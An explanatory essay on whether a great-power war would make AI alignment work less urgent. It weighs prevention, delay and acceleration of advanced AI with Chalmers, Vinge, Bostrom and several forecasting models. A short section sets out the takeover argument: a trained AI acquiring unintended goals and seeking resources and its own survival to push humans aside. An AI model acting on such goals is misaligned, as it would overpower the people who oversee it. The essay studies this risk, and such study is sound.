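# Whether a Great-Power War Would Make AI Alignment Work Less Urgent

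## What the question asks

A war between the world's most powerful states could change whether or when people build AI systems more capable than themselves. AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. This work may be less urgent than it looks if a war might delay or prevent the systems that worry alignment researchers most, and more urgent if a war would bring those systems sooner or make it harder to build them carefully.

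Suppose China invades Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the United States enters the war. The factories stop. AI companies elsewhere can keep using the chips they own but cannot buy the next generation, so they shelve the larger systems they had planned. A trustee of a foundation that funds alignment research asks whether the work can now wait until the factories reopen.

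The answer depends on details the trustee has left out: how long the factories will stay shut, whether anyone can build very capable AI without them, what the governments at war will do with the chips they have, and whether the researchers will still be available to hire in ten years. Unlike the trustee, most people face the question in peacetime, when they must decide how much weight to give a possible war. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists ways the world may have changed by 2035, including a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that cuts off the West's biggest source of chips.

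### Terms

A *great-power war* is open armed conflict between two or more of the most powerful states, with or without nuclear weapons. There is no agreed list of great powers, but every current list includes the United States and China, most include Russia, and some include India. *Great power conflict*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a narrower definition, an all-out conflict between the world's most powerful countries. The wider definition suits this question better because a limited naval war could close a chip factory as surely as a total war could. An invasion of Taiwan that the other great powers stayed out of would not count, though it might close the same factories.

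Hostility short of war does not count either, but it can matter for AI. 80,000 Hours points out that states on bad terms may neglect safety to develop a technology faster. AI could also be a cause of war. According to an article in Lawfare, Chinese leaders could look for ways to slow American progress if they came to believe that the United States was close to a breakthrough. In that case, the danger of war would be greatest when very capable AI was nearest, so the two would not be independent.

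*Advanced AI* means AI able to do most intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as people. The boundary is vague, and Ord compares it to the edge of a cloud on a mountain. Hikers cannot name the step at which they entered the cloud, but once they are higher up they all agree that they have been through it. *Compute* is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems.

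A *singularity* is a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, as AI systems build better AI systems. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers argues that such machines will exist within centuries unless something such as a catastrophe prevents it. Advanced AI could exist without a singularity if progress beyond the human level were slow.

An *existential catastrophe* is the extinction of humanity or the permanent loss of most of what it could have become. A *risk factor* raises the chance of such a catastrophe without being one itself. Tse (2018), in *Risks from great power conflicts*, compares a risk factor to tobacco, which leads to death through many different diseases. A great-power war could likewise lead to catastrophe in several ways, including through badly made AI.

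### Why misaligned AI might be dangerous

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing each system's goals line by line, and training can give a system goals that its developers did not intend. People can notice and correct this while the system is weak. The worry is that they may be unable to correct a system that can outplan them.

The best-known argument comes from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Thorstad (2024) describes and criticises it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. It starts from a singularity, in which self-improving AI far surpasses people within days, or at most a few years, and a single project gains a lead large enough to dominate the world. What happens next depends on the dominant system's goal. Two further premises are that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means,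 such as resources and their own survival. A system with a badly chosen goal would then have both a motive to push people aside and the power to do it.

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the assumption that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate through many rounds of self-improvement. He argues that good ideas become harder to find. Chipmakers kept up their regular doublings between 1971 and 2014 only by spending far more on research, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. He also cites work showing that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains at chess, weather prediction and protein folding. Physical limits close off some routes to growth. A single bottleneck can hold up everything else, and some of the likely bottlenecks are material, such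 as mines, power supply and chip plants. If he is right about those, a war that destroyed them would slow AI down too.

He claims only that advocates of a singularity owe much better evidence than they have given, not that he has shown it to be impossible. Philosophers and scientists have long been divided on the idea. Chalmers reviewed the 26 commentaries on his own earlier article and counted about four that treated a singularity as likely and about seven that rejected the idea outright.

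Thorstad's criticism does not rule out all of the danger, because other writers have argued that AI could cause a catastrophe without a singularity. He replies that these writers have more to prove, because they must explain how systems with more ordinary powers, such as hacking, money and influence, could permanently disempower humanity. Someone who thinks nobody can explain this will give alignment work little priority with or without a war, so the question about war matters only to people who already take the danger seriously.

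### Importance and urgency

The urgency of alignment work is distinct from its importance, and a war can raise one while lowering the other. *Importance* is the expected value of a unit of work, whenever someone does it. *Urgency* is how much the world loses if people do the same work later instead of now.

An example with invented numbers shows how work can be important without being urgent. A team has a two-year project that will cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point if it is finished before advanced AI arrives, and will achieve nothing if it is finished later. In peacetime, the team thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody will eventually build advanced AI, but is sure that nobody will do so within 20 years. The project is therefore worth 0.9 of a percentage point whether the team starts now or in five years, so it has some importance but no urgency.

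Then war breaks out, and the team sees two equally likely results. Either the fighting ruins the chip industry and nobody ever builds advanced AI, or the governments at war start crash programmes and have it in four years. The project is now worth only half a point, and if the team waits five years it is worth nothing, because it would come too late in the one case where it could help. Its importance has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, while its urgency has risen from zero to 0.5. A war can also make the project less urgent. If advanced AI was certain to arrive in four years and a war delays it to twenty, the project matters as much as before, but the team can safely leave it for a while.

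In practice, the date of research affects its quality as well as its chance of being in time. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), attributes part of the difference in quality to what he calls nearsightedness. People working long before a danger arrives may pick the wrong danger or the wrong way of meeting it, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done too early is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. If so, urgency can even be negative. But training researchers, founding organisations and changing a field's direction bring benefits over the years that follow, and Ord thought that such work might be worth ten times as much now as later. Some research also has stages that must be done one after another. Alignment work as a whole may therefore have no single level of urgency.

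Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a formula that helps to keep these effects apart. The value of a little extra work on a problem is the chance that people will face the problem, multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumes that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work that people put in. The contribution of one more unit then shrinks in proportion to that total. In symbols,

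v ∝ p × n / r

where v is the value of the extra unit, p is the chance of facing the problem, n is how well aimed the unit is, and r is all the relevant work that people will do before they need the solution. A war could change any of the three. It could lower p by ending AI development. It could raise r by giving researchers more years, or lower r by scattering them. A later deadline would also make work done today less well aimed, which lowers n.

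The formula assumes that work done now does not affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that attention to a problem attracts more attention, so that someone who adds 1% to the total today leaves it 1% higher from then on. Because only the logarithm of the total matters, that 1% is worth the same whether the deadline is near or far, and a delay would not reduce the value of today's work. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

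The importance and urgency of alignment work do not settle whether war is a bigger problem than misaligned AI. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to discussing the singularity because he considered environmental catastrophe and then nuclear war more important. Chalmers replied that the greater importance of one topic does not make another unimportant. He thought even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it. That is a fair answer to McDermott, but the trustee is pointing out something different, that the war may have changed the prospects of AI itself. A change in p affects the value of alignment work however important other topics are.

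### Four things a war could do to AI development

A war could prevent advanced AI, delay it, leave its pace unchanged, or speed it up.

*Prevention* means that nobody ever builds advanced AI. This is the plainest way for a war to make alignment work less important. If there is a 10% chance that war will rule out advanced AI for good, the work loses about 10% of its value. This estimate assumes that the prevention is permanent, since a civilisation that rebuilds its chip industry after two centuries will face the problem then. It also assumes that the work has little value apart from advanced AI, though some of it may make today's weaker systems more reliable too. Cotton-Barratt notes that a possible catastrophe lowers the value of work that becomes useful late more than that of work that becomes useful soon. The same chance of war that lowers the value of alignment research in general can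 therefore favour research meant for AI that arrives early.

*Delay* means that people build advanced AI, but later than they would have in peace. It lowers urgency if alignment researchers can use the added time, which requires that they survive, keep their funding and have systems to study that resemble the ones that will eventually matter. It may also lower importance if many more people join the work in the extra years. Thorstad makes a similar point about distant dangers, arguing that safety methods designed for today's technology may be irrelevant to what replaces it, and that later generations will know more and have more money to spend. But if the war sends alignment researchers into other jobs and nobody replaces them, less work gets done in total and each remaining unit counts for more. In his essay for Forethought, Ord accepts that advanced AI could be decades away but says this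 is no reason to "slack off", because nobody knows whether the race against its arrival is a sprint or a marathon, and time is short in either case.

A war could also leave the pace of AI development unchanged, for example if the fighting stayed far from the chip supply or if wartime losses slowed development as much as increased military spending sped it up. Alignment work would then be as valuable as before, unless the war changed something other than when advanced AI arrives, such as how openly researchers share results or whether rival governments can agree on limits.

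The last possibility is that a war would speed up AI. Wars typically accelerate technological development, often with public money, and Tse adds that governments become more willing to take risks to be first. Advanced AI would then arrive sooner, and fewer people would have worked on alignment by that time, so the work would be both more important and more urgent. But further alignment work would lose its value if advanced AI came too soon for any research to finish, or if the officials in charge had no interest in using the results.

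One war could have several of these effects at once, in different countries or at different times. Two comments on a forum post, *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, make different predictions about roughly the same war over Taiwan. One commenter expects cyberattacks, ruined power grids and the collapse of trade to delay dangerous AI considerably in both China and the United States. The other expects the loss of Taiwanese chips to leave the two countries with about equal compute. Neither country would then have a lead it could give up for safety, and a developer that found its system misaligned would be under pressure to continue anyway. Both predictions could be right, because a war could delay advanced AI and also make the race to build it tighter.

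### The three main views

The first view is that a great-power war could prevent a singularity altogether, so alignment work is worth less than it would be if peace were certain.

On the second view, a war would only postpone the problem. Alignment researchers would have more time, so their work would be less urgent but not much less important.

People who hold the third view expect a war to make alignment harder and more urgent, because governments would rush to build AI in secret and be reluctant to cooperate.

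## The view that a war could prevent a singularity

Forecasters of advanced AI usually assume that factories, power stations and universities will keep running. Many extend a past trend, such as the doubling of computing speed, which can continue only while people keep making faster chips. A large nuclear war could end chipmaking along with the rest of industrial civilisation, and nobody would then build the systems that alignment researchers are preparing for. On this view, every prediction of a singularity depends on avoiding such a war, even if the forecaster doesn't say so.

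Computing may be unusually easy to lose. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (2005) described a scenario called "The Machines Stop". Chips are in almost everything, and many are alike, so a single cause could disable a great many at once. One such cause is an electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which can wreck electronics over a wide area. Vinge called pulse attacks an obvious and credible threat. He thought people ignored the danger because each new use of chips was so rewarding. He wanted to encourage hobbyists who could still build things without semiconductors, because he thought they might save civilisation, even if they would not save many lives.

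### Chalmers's argument and its exceptions

In his 2010 article, Chalmers made the same condition an explicit part of his argument for a singularity. He distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. *AI*, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average person. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. *AI++* is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

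1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. Absent defeaters, AI++ will follow soon after AI+.

It follows that AI++ will exist before too long, again absent defeaters.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it much faster.

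The second premise depends on how people first make AI. Copying a human brain more exactly would not produce a more intelligent one. With machine learning, developers can make more intelligent systems by improving the learning algorithm and extending the training. Chalmers expects AI to come from a method that can be improved in this way, or from one that soon leads to such a method.

The third premise rests on the statistician I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines can design one better than itself, and that its successor can do the same. The argument works only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design. Chalmers thinks denying this assumption is the most promising way to oppose the argument.

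War bears on this reasoning only through the words "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent beings, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He claims that this capacity exists or soon will, and that only bad circumstances (*situational* defeaters) or a lack of will (*motivational* defeaters) could stop people from using it. He kept the definition narrow on purpose. If it covered anything that prevents a singularity, he would be claiming only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

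War is a situational defeater, and Chalmers describes its effect in two ways. When he sets out the premises, he says that a nuclear war might set technology back enormously. When he later reviews the obstacles, he says he cannot exclude a global war that stops technological progress entirely. Only the second would prevent a singularity. His timetable also allows for a long setback, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A war that delayed the first AI by fifty years would still be consistent with it. Other defenders of the argument have set tighter limits, such as 150 years for the first step and twenty for each of the next two, but even then a war would probably have to delay the first step by generations to make it miss these limits.

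Chalmers does not estimate how likely a war of this kind is. He says that reasoning about AI cannot rule out defeaters and that people must judge their likelihood on other grounds. He guesses that the most likely defeaters are motivational, and thinks it far from obvious that there will be any. He therefore supports the claim that a war *could* prevent a singularity, but not that one probably will.

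Two further points in Chalmers's account suggest that alignment could still matter even if a singularity were prevented. First, a defeater can occur at any stage, including after people have built AI but before AI++ exists. A war at that stage might prevent a singularity, but advanced AI would already exist, along with any danger from its misalignment. Second, Chalmers allows that artificial systems might themselves cause the disaster that stops progress. Better alignment would make such a disaster less likely, so its possibility is a reason to do more alignment work.

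### Vinge's futures without a singularity

Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in this sense. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge 2005), given at a futurist conference, called a singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* scenario, which is close to saying that he expected one unless something prevented it. He said it might not happen if software failed to keep up with hardware, or if a catastrophe intervened. He also found catastrophe useful as a novelist, telling the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that an incredibly big disaster that sets technology back lets an author set a story in a future that readers can still understand.

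Vinge's fullest account of how a singularity might fail to happen is a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007). He repeated that he still expected a singularity unless there was a catastrophe, then described futures in which it never comes. They begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which programmers never work out how to write the software for AI and ever larger software projects collapse. Because nobody can make good use of faster chips, demand for them falls, and manufacturers stop improving them before reaching any physical limit. Research in materials science then stagnates too, partly because better computers aren't available. By 2040 in this scenario, elderly computer enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking what happened to the singularity.

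Vinge then sketched three ways in which history might continue from there.

"A Return to MADness" takes its name from mutually assured destruction (MAD), the doctrine that each nuclear power deters attack by being able to destroy its attacker in return. Vinge thought that people worried about nuclear terrorism had forgotten how narrowly the world survived the years from 1970 to 1990, when governments might have used tens of thousands of nuclear weapons within days. He considered a return to such a standoff very plausible, and likely to destroy civilisation if environmental stress made it worse. According to the Long Now Foundation, which hosted his talk, Vinge described a war that takes one "bad afternoon", after which the survivors fall back to the Stone Age and slowly die out. In his slides, he was less definite about how such a war would end. He was sceptical of early claims about nuclear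 winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, but thought the effects of the largest possible exchange were very uncertain.

In the hopeful alternative, "The Golden Age", the world's population shrinks peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and civilisation lasts for tens of thousands of years.

In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly bring civilisation down and people rebuild it. Vinge found this much more plausible than the Golden Age, though he admitted that almost nothing is known about such cycles except that the worst could probably kill everyone.

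In the 2007 talk, the war comes after AI has already failed for lack of software. According to the Foundation's account, a singularity might have cured the environmental stresses that help cause the war. If anything, this suggests that a lack of advanced AI could make war more likely. Alignment work would be unnecessary in such a world, but the software failure would have made it so before the war began. AI software has also improved a great deal since 2007, and demand for chips has grown with it, so the scenario's starting point now looks much less likely. The catastrophe he listed separately in 2005 better supports the first view.

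In *MADness*, a short essay for the website Edge, Vinge (2013) later ranked war between great nations as his top worry. He observed that most dangers are either likely but survivable or deadly but very improbable in the near future, whereas such a war is both likely in the next few decades and capable of destroying civilisation. He ranked it first by likelihood multiplied by destructiveness, for as long as humanity lives in a space smaller than the reach of its weapons. The twentieth century was the only test so far, and he thought humanity survived it more through luck than wisdom. Under mutually assured destruction, he wrote, hundreds of thousands of the ablest people in the richest countries work on a mutually unsurvivable outcome, with automated systems that act faster than anyone can think. He concluded that if people avoid blowing themselves up, they will have time to create marvels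 beyond imagination.

He gave no figures for either factor, so his ranking of the dangers is a judgement. It implies that people should work hard to avoid war, but he did not say that they should work less on AI safety.

### Three routes to prevention

A war could permanently prevent advanced AI by causing extinction, a collapse from which nobody recovers, or a lasting halt to research. Each would affect alignment work differently.

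Extinction is the simplest way a war could prevent a singularity, since nobody would be left to build anything, but people who study nuclear war tend to consider it the least likely. A commenter on the forum post *nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* agreed that direct extinction is not the main reason to pay attention to nuclear war, but thought the post underrated the harm to civilisation. A war that wrecked the nuclear powers could also disrupt international cooperation, undo some of the good features of modern democracies, and release other weapons such as engineered diseases. Apart from the engineered diseases, these harms would do little to stop AI, but they would leave a worse world in which to develop it.

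In a *collapse without recovery*, survivors would never regain the ability to make advanced chips. In an interview with the science-fiction magazine *Lightspeed*, Vernor Vinge was fairly hopeful about recovery, because survivors would know what is possible and could mine the ruins of cities for metal. He made an exception for fossil fuels, since earlier generations have already taken the most accessible deposits, and he thought it entirely plausible that there are disasters "that nobody ever climbs out of". The most hopeful guess he repeated, from the novelist David Weber, was that parts of the world would regain the technology of 1800 to 1900 within a lifetime, which would still be far from enough to build a chip factory.

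Over repeated cycles of collapse and recovery, the chance that someone will have built advanced AI adds up. Suppose that in each turn of Vinge's wheel there is a 20% chance that people build advanced AI before the next fall, a 5% chance that the disaster kills everyone, and a 75% chance that survivors start again. If those odds stay the same, the chance that somebody eventually builds advanced AI is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. These figures are invented, but for repeated disasters to prevent AI permanently, either one must kill everyone fairly early or each recovery must be harder than the last, perhaps because fuel has run out.

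A lasting halt to AI would not require physical destruction. The survivors of a terrible war, especially one they blamed on AI, might decide never to build such systems again, and Chalmers mentions legal, financial and military means by which governments could enforce that decision. This is a motivational defeater, the kind he considers most likely, but he doubts that active prevention would work indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether their government might try to prevent AI, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. The history of nuclear weapons is also discouraging, because governments went on to build far more powerful bombs after seeing what the first ones did to two cities.

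Alignment research would also still be useful after a halt. Later generations would have to decide whether to keep the ban, and they would decide better if they knew whether anyone could build advanced AI safely. If they lifted the ban, they would need the research to build it safely.

### From a possible war to less urgent work

The argument that alignment work is less urgent because a war could prevent a singularity depends on prevention being likely. The chance of permanent prevention is the chance that a war comes before advanced AI, multiplied by the chance that such a war rules out advanced AI for good. If each is 10%, the product is 1%, and alignment work loses about one hundredth of its value. Suppose the trustee considers alignment work twice as valuable as the next-best cause, and a war would not affect the value of that other cause. The trustee should then switch only if prevention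 is more likely than not, which would require each chance to be a little over 70% if the two were equal.

A war would also affect the other cause. If it led to extinction, almost all work for the long-term future would be worthless, including research on pandemics and the climate, so the possibility of extinction gives the trustee little reason to prefer one such cause to another. A war would weaken the case for alignment work in particular only if it left people alive without advanced AI.

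Waiting to see whether a war comes is also risky. It would save the trustee some money if a war ended AI development for good, but if peace holds, the researchers will have lost years that they may need. On these numbers, peace or a survivable war is much more likely than a war that ends AI development for good.

Some people who took the prospect of a singularity seriously thought a war was unlikely to prevent one. In 2011, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong discussed nuclear war under a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011), an organisation that worked on safe AI. The commenter thought immediate extinction very unlikely but feared that a war might cripple civilisation too badly for it ever to reach a good singularity. They put the chance of nuclear war preventing a good singularity at between 0.1% and 1%.

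Another reader asked what the percentage measured. It could mean that a nuclear war, if it happened, would reduce the chance of a good singularity by at most 1%, or that the possibility of nuclear war reduces that chance today by at most 1%. If the probability of nuclear war is 10%, the second reading implies that an actual war would cut the chance of a good singularity by up to 10%, ten times as much as on the first. The estimate was a personal guess, but even on the more pessimistic reading, the possibility of war would reduce the value of alignment work by no more than about 1%. The reduction might be smaller, because the commenter also expected people in an unstable society to be less careful with advanced technology. Some of the good outcomes could then be lost to badly made AI, which alignment work might help prevent.

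Anyone who hopes for a good singularity would also regard its permanent prevention as an existential catastrophe, even if billions of people survived, because they expect a singularity to bring benefits on the scale that Chalmers lists, such as an end to disease and poverty. Vinge's Golden Age suggests that a future without a singularity could still be very good, but that future does not include a great war.

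How bad it would be for a war to prevent a singularity depends on what people expect from AI. Suppose somebody values a good singularity at 100, humanity's survival without one at 10, and extinction at 0, and thinks that advanced AI will lead either to a good singularity or to extinction. Leaving aside the people the war would kill, that person should regret permanent prevention if the chance of a good outcome is above 10% and welcome it if the chance is lower. Successful alignment research raises that chance, so it also increases what would be lost if a war prevented a singularity. Someone who thinks a war could do so therefore has a strong reason to help keep the peace, and that reason grows stronger as alignment research progresses.

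In the LessWrong discussion, one reader replied to the estimate that they suspected, unhappily, that a nuclear war short of an existential catastrophe would reduce existential risk overall, because people would have more time to think about the dangers while they rebuilt. The reader added that trying to cause such a war was probably not a winning strategy.

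## The view that a war would postpone the problem and give alignment more time

Most wars between great powers would leave many survivors, who would still have libraries, wrecked factories to copy, and the same reasons to want better machines. Many people therefore expect a war to delay advanced AI rather than prevent it. If they are right, the trustee's foundation will still face the alignment problem, but later, and could use the extra time to prepare.

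### Why a halt would probably end

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated a general form of this expectation, the *technological completion conjecture*, in *The Future of Humanity*. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Machine intelligence beyond the human level would be one such capability, if the laws of physics allow it.

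The conjecture gives no dates. Funding decisions can speed up one capability and delay another, but Bostrom expects the neglected ones to arrive eventually. People may reach them by an indirect route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort. By this reasoning, a war that destroyed the chip industry would delay advanced AI but not prevent it. A permanent ban on AI would also become harder to maintain, because progress in neighbouring fields would keep reducing the effort needed to break it.

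Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if some capability is too difficult for any amount of effort to reach, or if people never develop a capability they could, even though research in general continues. War matters most to the conjecture's condition, which is that research does not effectively end. Someone could accept the conjecture and doubt that this condition will hold, but it is easy to meet. Research would not effectively end if the world went twenty years without new chips, or if several countries lost their universities while others carried on.

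Bostrom sorts humanity's long-term prospects into four families. In *extinction*, the species dies out. In *recurrent collapse*, civilisation falls and rises again indefinitely. In a *plateau*, technology levels off near today's level or moderately above it and stays there. In *posthumanity*, a sudden singularity or slow growth brings technology or wealth to a level that radically changes the human condition.

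A war could permanently prevent advanced AI only by causing extinction, endless collapse or a plateau, and Bostrom doubted that any of these was likely. He thought that even an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would probably not cause extinction. Every past collapse has been local. A future one might be global, but he found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive without ever being able to rebuild. He regarded a collapse that people could recover from as an enormous loss of life but a small setback for humanity in the long run.

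Collapses can recur forever only if no civilisation learns to overcome their cause and that cause never kills everyone. As with Vinge's wheel, each cycle is another chance for the pattern to end.

A plateau would require either technical barriers that block every route to posthumanity or a worldwide refusal to go further. The refusal would have to last for tens of thousands of years and leave no country or underground movement able to continue the research. Bostrom added that the means of enforcing it, such as global surveillance or mind control, might themselves change the human condition. But he thought a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapses, because a very stable regime might choose to keep things as they are. The winner of a great-power war could conceivably be such a regime.

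These arguments give much stronger support for a halt ending within some thousands of years than for one ending within decades. The difference matters to the trustee because today's alignment researchers could still be working on the problem after a ten-year delay, but after a thousand years their results would at best survive as old documents.

### What a delay is worth

The case for welcoming extra time is simple. If work on more capable AI stops and work on alignment goes on, alignment catches up.

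In 2011, LessWrong users debated a version of this argument, asking whether a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with climatic effects that killed a billion people, would make a good singularity more or less likely. One participant expected such a war to raise every existential risk, because governments would have less to spend on prevention and frightened societies would develop new technologies without adequate safeguards. The participant conceded that this danger would disappear if technological progress stopped completely. Someone objected that a complete stop would keep people from ever going beyond their biological limits, which might be almost as bad as extinction. The reply was that a halt would be temporary, and that twenty years without new technologies would be better than a rush of them that destroyed everyone.

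That comparison assumes that the rush ends in disaster, in which case anybody would choose the halt. If a rush instead has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a halt lowers that to 8%, the reduction of two percentage points has to be weighed against the harm done by the war.

Another participant thought that the debate paid too much attention to delay as such. A delay has some direct effects, such as leaving more time for an asteroid to strike. But an event large enough to delay a singularity probably changes the odds of a good one by much more than the delay does. Suppose that twenty quiet years would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 15%. If a war provided those years but also left governments too mistrustful to agree on any limits, and this added eight percentage points, the chance would rise to 23%.

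The other effects of a war could also improve safety if the shock made governments more careful. The same participant doubted that anyone could answer the question without a detailed model of how a singularity would happen, including whether faster hardware makes it safer or more dangerous.

### Which research could continue

A war that delays AI by twenty years may allow much less than twenty years' worth of alignment research. Researchers need salaries, electricity and, for many projects, computers, all of which a war could make scarce. If the work continued at a quarter of its peacetime pace, the delay would yield five years' worth.

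Theoretical work and training new researchers require little besides people. Other work consists of experiments on AI systems, such as testing whether a model deceives its users, trying new training methods, or studying what happens inside a model (*interpretability*). Running an existing model takes far fewer chips than training a new one, so most experiments on today's models could continue if a chip factory in Taiwan closed. They would stop if a government took over the data centres or classified the models.

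Access to capable models may matter more than time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that slowing AI development in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He says the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and he compares using them for alignment research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, whose staff can study its models from the inside, so he is well placed to judge this, though he offers no measurements. If he is right, a delay now would be more useful than one in 2023, but only to researchers who could still use the models.

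Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, divides safety research into the periods before and after a system ready to become advanced AI first exists. Before then, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theory, but they do not know the final design, and he expects moderate progress. Once they have the system, he expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. After that, he expects progress to return to its earlier rate for several years and finally become very slow.

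A war that closed the chip factories before anyone had such a system would lengthen the period of moderate progress. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year in that period. Ten extra years would reduce it to about 12%. If a year of work on the finished system would halve the chance, that year would reduce it from 20% to 10%. These rates are invented, but they show why Bostrom recommends going quickly until the system exists and then pausing before its full release, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A war would probably cause the delay before the system exists, when extra time is less useful.

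### Overhang

An *overhang* is a stock of one ingredient of AI that builds up while another is missing. Bostrom discussed a hardware overhang in *Superintelligence* (2014). If chips keep improving before anyone knows how to write the software, the first working program will have a great deal of computing power to use, and its intelligence may grow very fast.

*Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's notes on the book, lists his other reasons for thinking that faster hardware progress is probably bad. AI would arrive sooner, developers could succeed by brute force with less understanding of what they had built, and small projects, which he thought less likely to care about safety, would have a better chance. But he also thought a faster rise in intelligence was more likely to leave a single decision-maker in charge, which he counted as an advantage. A war that destroyed chip factories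 would slow hardware progress, so his reasoning gives some support to the view that the delay would help.

But the benefit could shrink when the factories reopened. Suppose that each year in peacetime, developers use four times as much compute and better algorithms make each unit three times as effective. Their *effective compute*, which counts both, then grows twelvefold a year. A war closes the factories for ten years, and the armed forces take over the existing data centres. Researchers keep improving algorithms on paper, but only twofold a year, so by the end of the war the algorithms are about a thousand times as effective as they were at the start.

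The first developer to regain its pre-war compute would gain that factor of a thousand at once, which would have taken almost three years in peacetime. The ten-year closure would therefore have delayed AI by only about seven years, plus the time needed to rebuild. Chipmakers would also have plans for factories that the war had stopped them from building, so they could catch up faster by starting with the best design instead of repeating the intermediate generations.

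An overhang of this size may be unlikely, because developers find out which algorithms work by trying them on large systems. Without chips, theoretical progress would be slow, and some of it would turn out to be wrong. Alignment researchers might also develop methods during the halt. But those methods would need testing too, and a sudden jump would leave little time for it. Developers would pass quickly through the systems just short of advanced AI, which are probably the most useful ones to study.

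### State risks and step risks

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. According to *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, an asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Nuclear war is also a state risk for as long as rival governments keep large arsenals. A *step risk* comes from moving into a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The creation of advanced AI is perhaps the clearest example.

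A delay gives people a chance to lower the step risk, but it adds another year of state risk for every year they wait. Let x₀ be the chance that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe if it arrives on the peacetime date, and x₁ the chance if it arrives T years later. Let s be the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes in the meantime. The delay improves humanity's prospects if

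(1 − s)^T × (1 − x₁) > 1 − x₀

s depends partly on the chance that nuclear deterrence fails. *Brief Discussion of Asteroid & Nuclear Risk from paper by Hellman*, a post on LessWrong, quotes an estimate of about 1% a year. Hellman calculated that one type of failure alone contributed between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, and he judged the total to be higher. He assumed that the rate stays constant and that the first fifty years of deterrence are a fair guide to later ones.

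At 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure in twenty years is 18%. If every failure were an existential catastrophe and x₀ were 20%, a twenty-year delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from AI to about 2%. If only one failure in twenty led to an existential catastrophe, cutting the risk from AI to 19.2% would be enough. Delay is therefore easier to justify for someone who expects humanity to recover from a nuclear war than for someone who fears that such a war would end technological civilisation for good.

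Both calculations use a peacetime figure for s, but waiting could be more dangerous after a war than in peacetime. After a conventional war, the losers might still have their nuclear weapons and new reasons to use them. After a nuclear war, the arsenals might be smaller, but a poorer and hungrier world would be less able to withstand another disaster.

Bostrom credits Binder, who published a simple model of the timing in 2021, with the rule that it is best to stop waiting when the yearly percentage gain in the chance of a safe transition has fallen to the yearly background risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also weighs AI risk against background risk, and its author was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent. The same analysis implies that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so spreading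 safety techniques may not always make the world safer.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged the state risk before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, which is largely why he preferred slower hardware. Kenzi Amodei raised an objection, included in the notes in *Superintelligence 27*. Nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations among some 10²² detectable stars, so something must almost always stop life from spreading through space. That obstacle is probably not misaligned AI, because a powerful AI would spread and be visible. If the obstacle still lies ahead of us, people should worry more about dangers that come before AI. Readers replied that an AI could destroy its makers without spreading, and that the obstacle may lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of cellular life. Because so little is known about any of these steps, the objection is a weak reason to raise the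 estimate of s.

### AI as a way out of nuclear danger

Some people think any delay in developing AI is a mistake, because AI is the best way to end the danger of nuclear war. One version of this argument, made after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, starts from the point that a constant yearly risk of nuclear war makes such a war almost certain eventually. At 1% a year, the chance over a century is 63%. Financial, ecological and political crises that humanity could survive on their own add to the risk, because any of them can lead to war.

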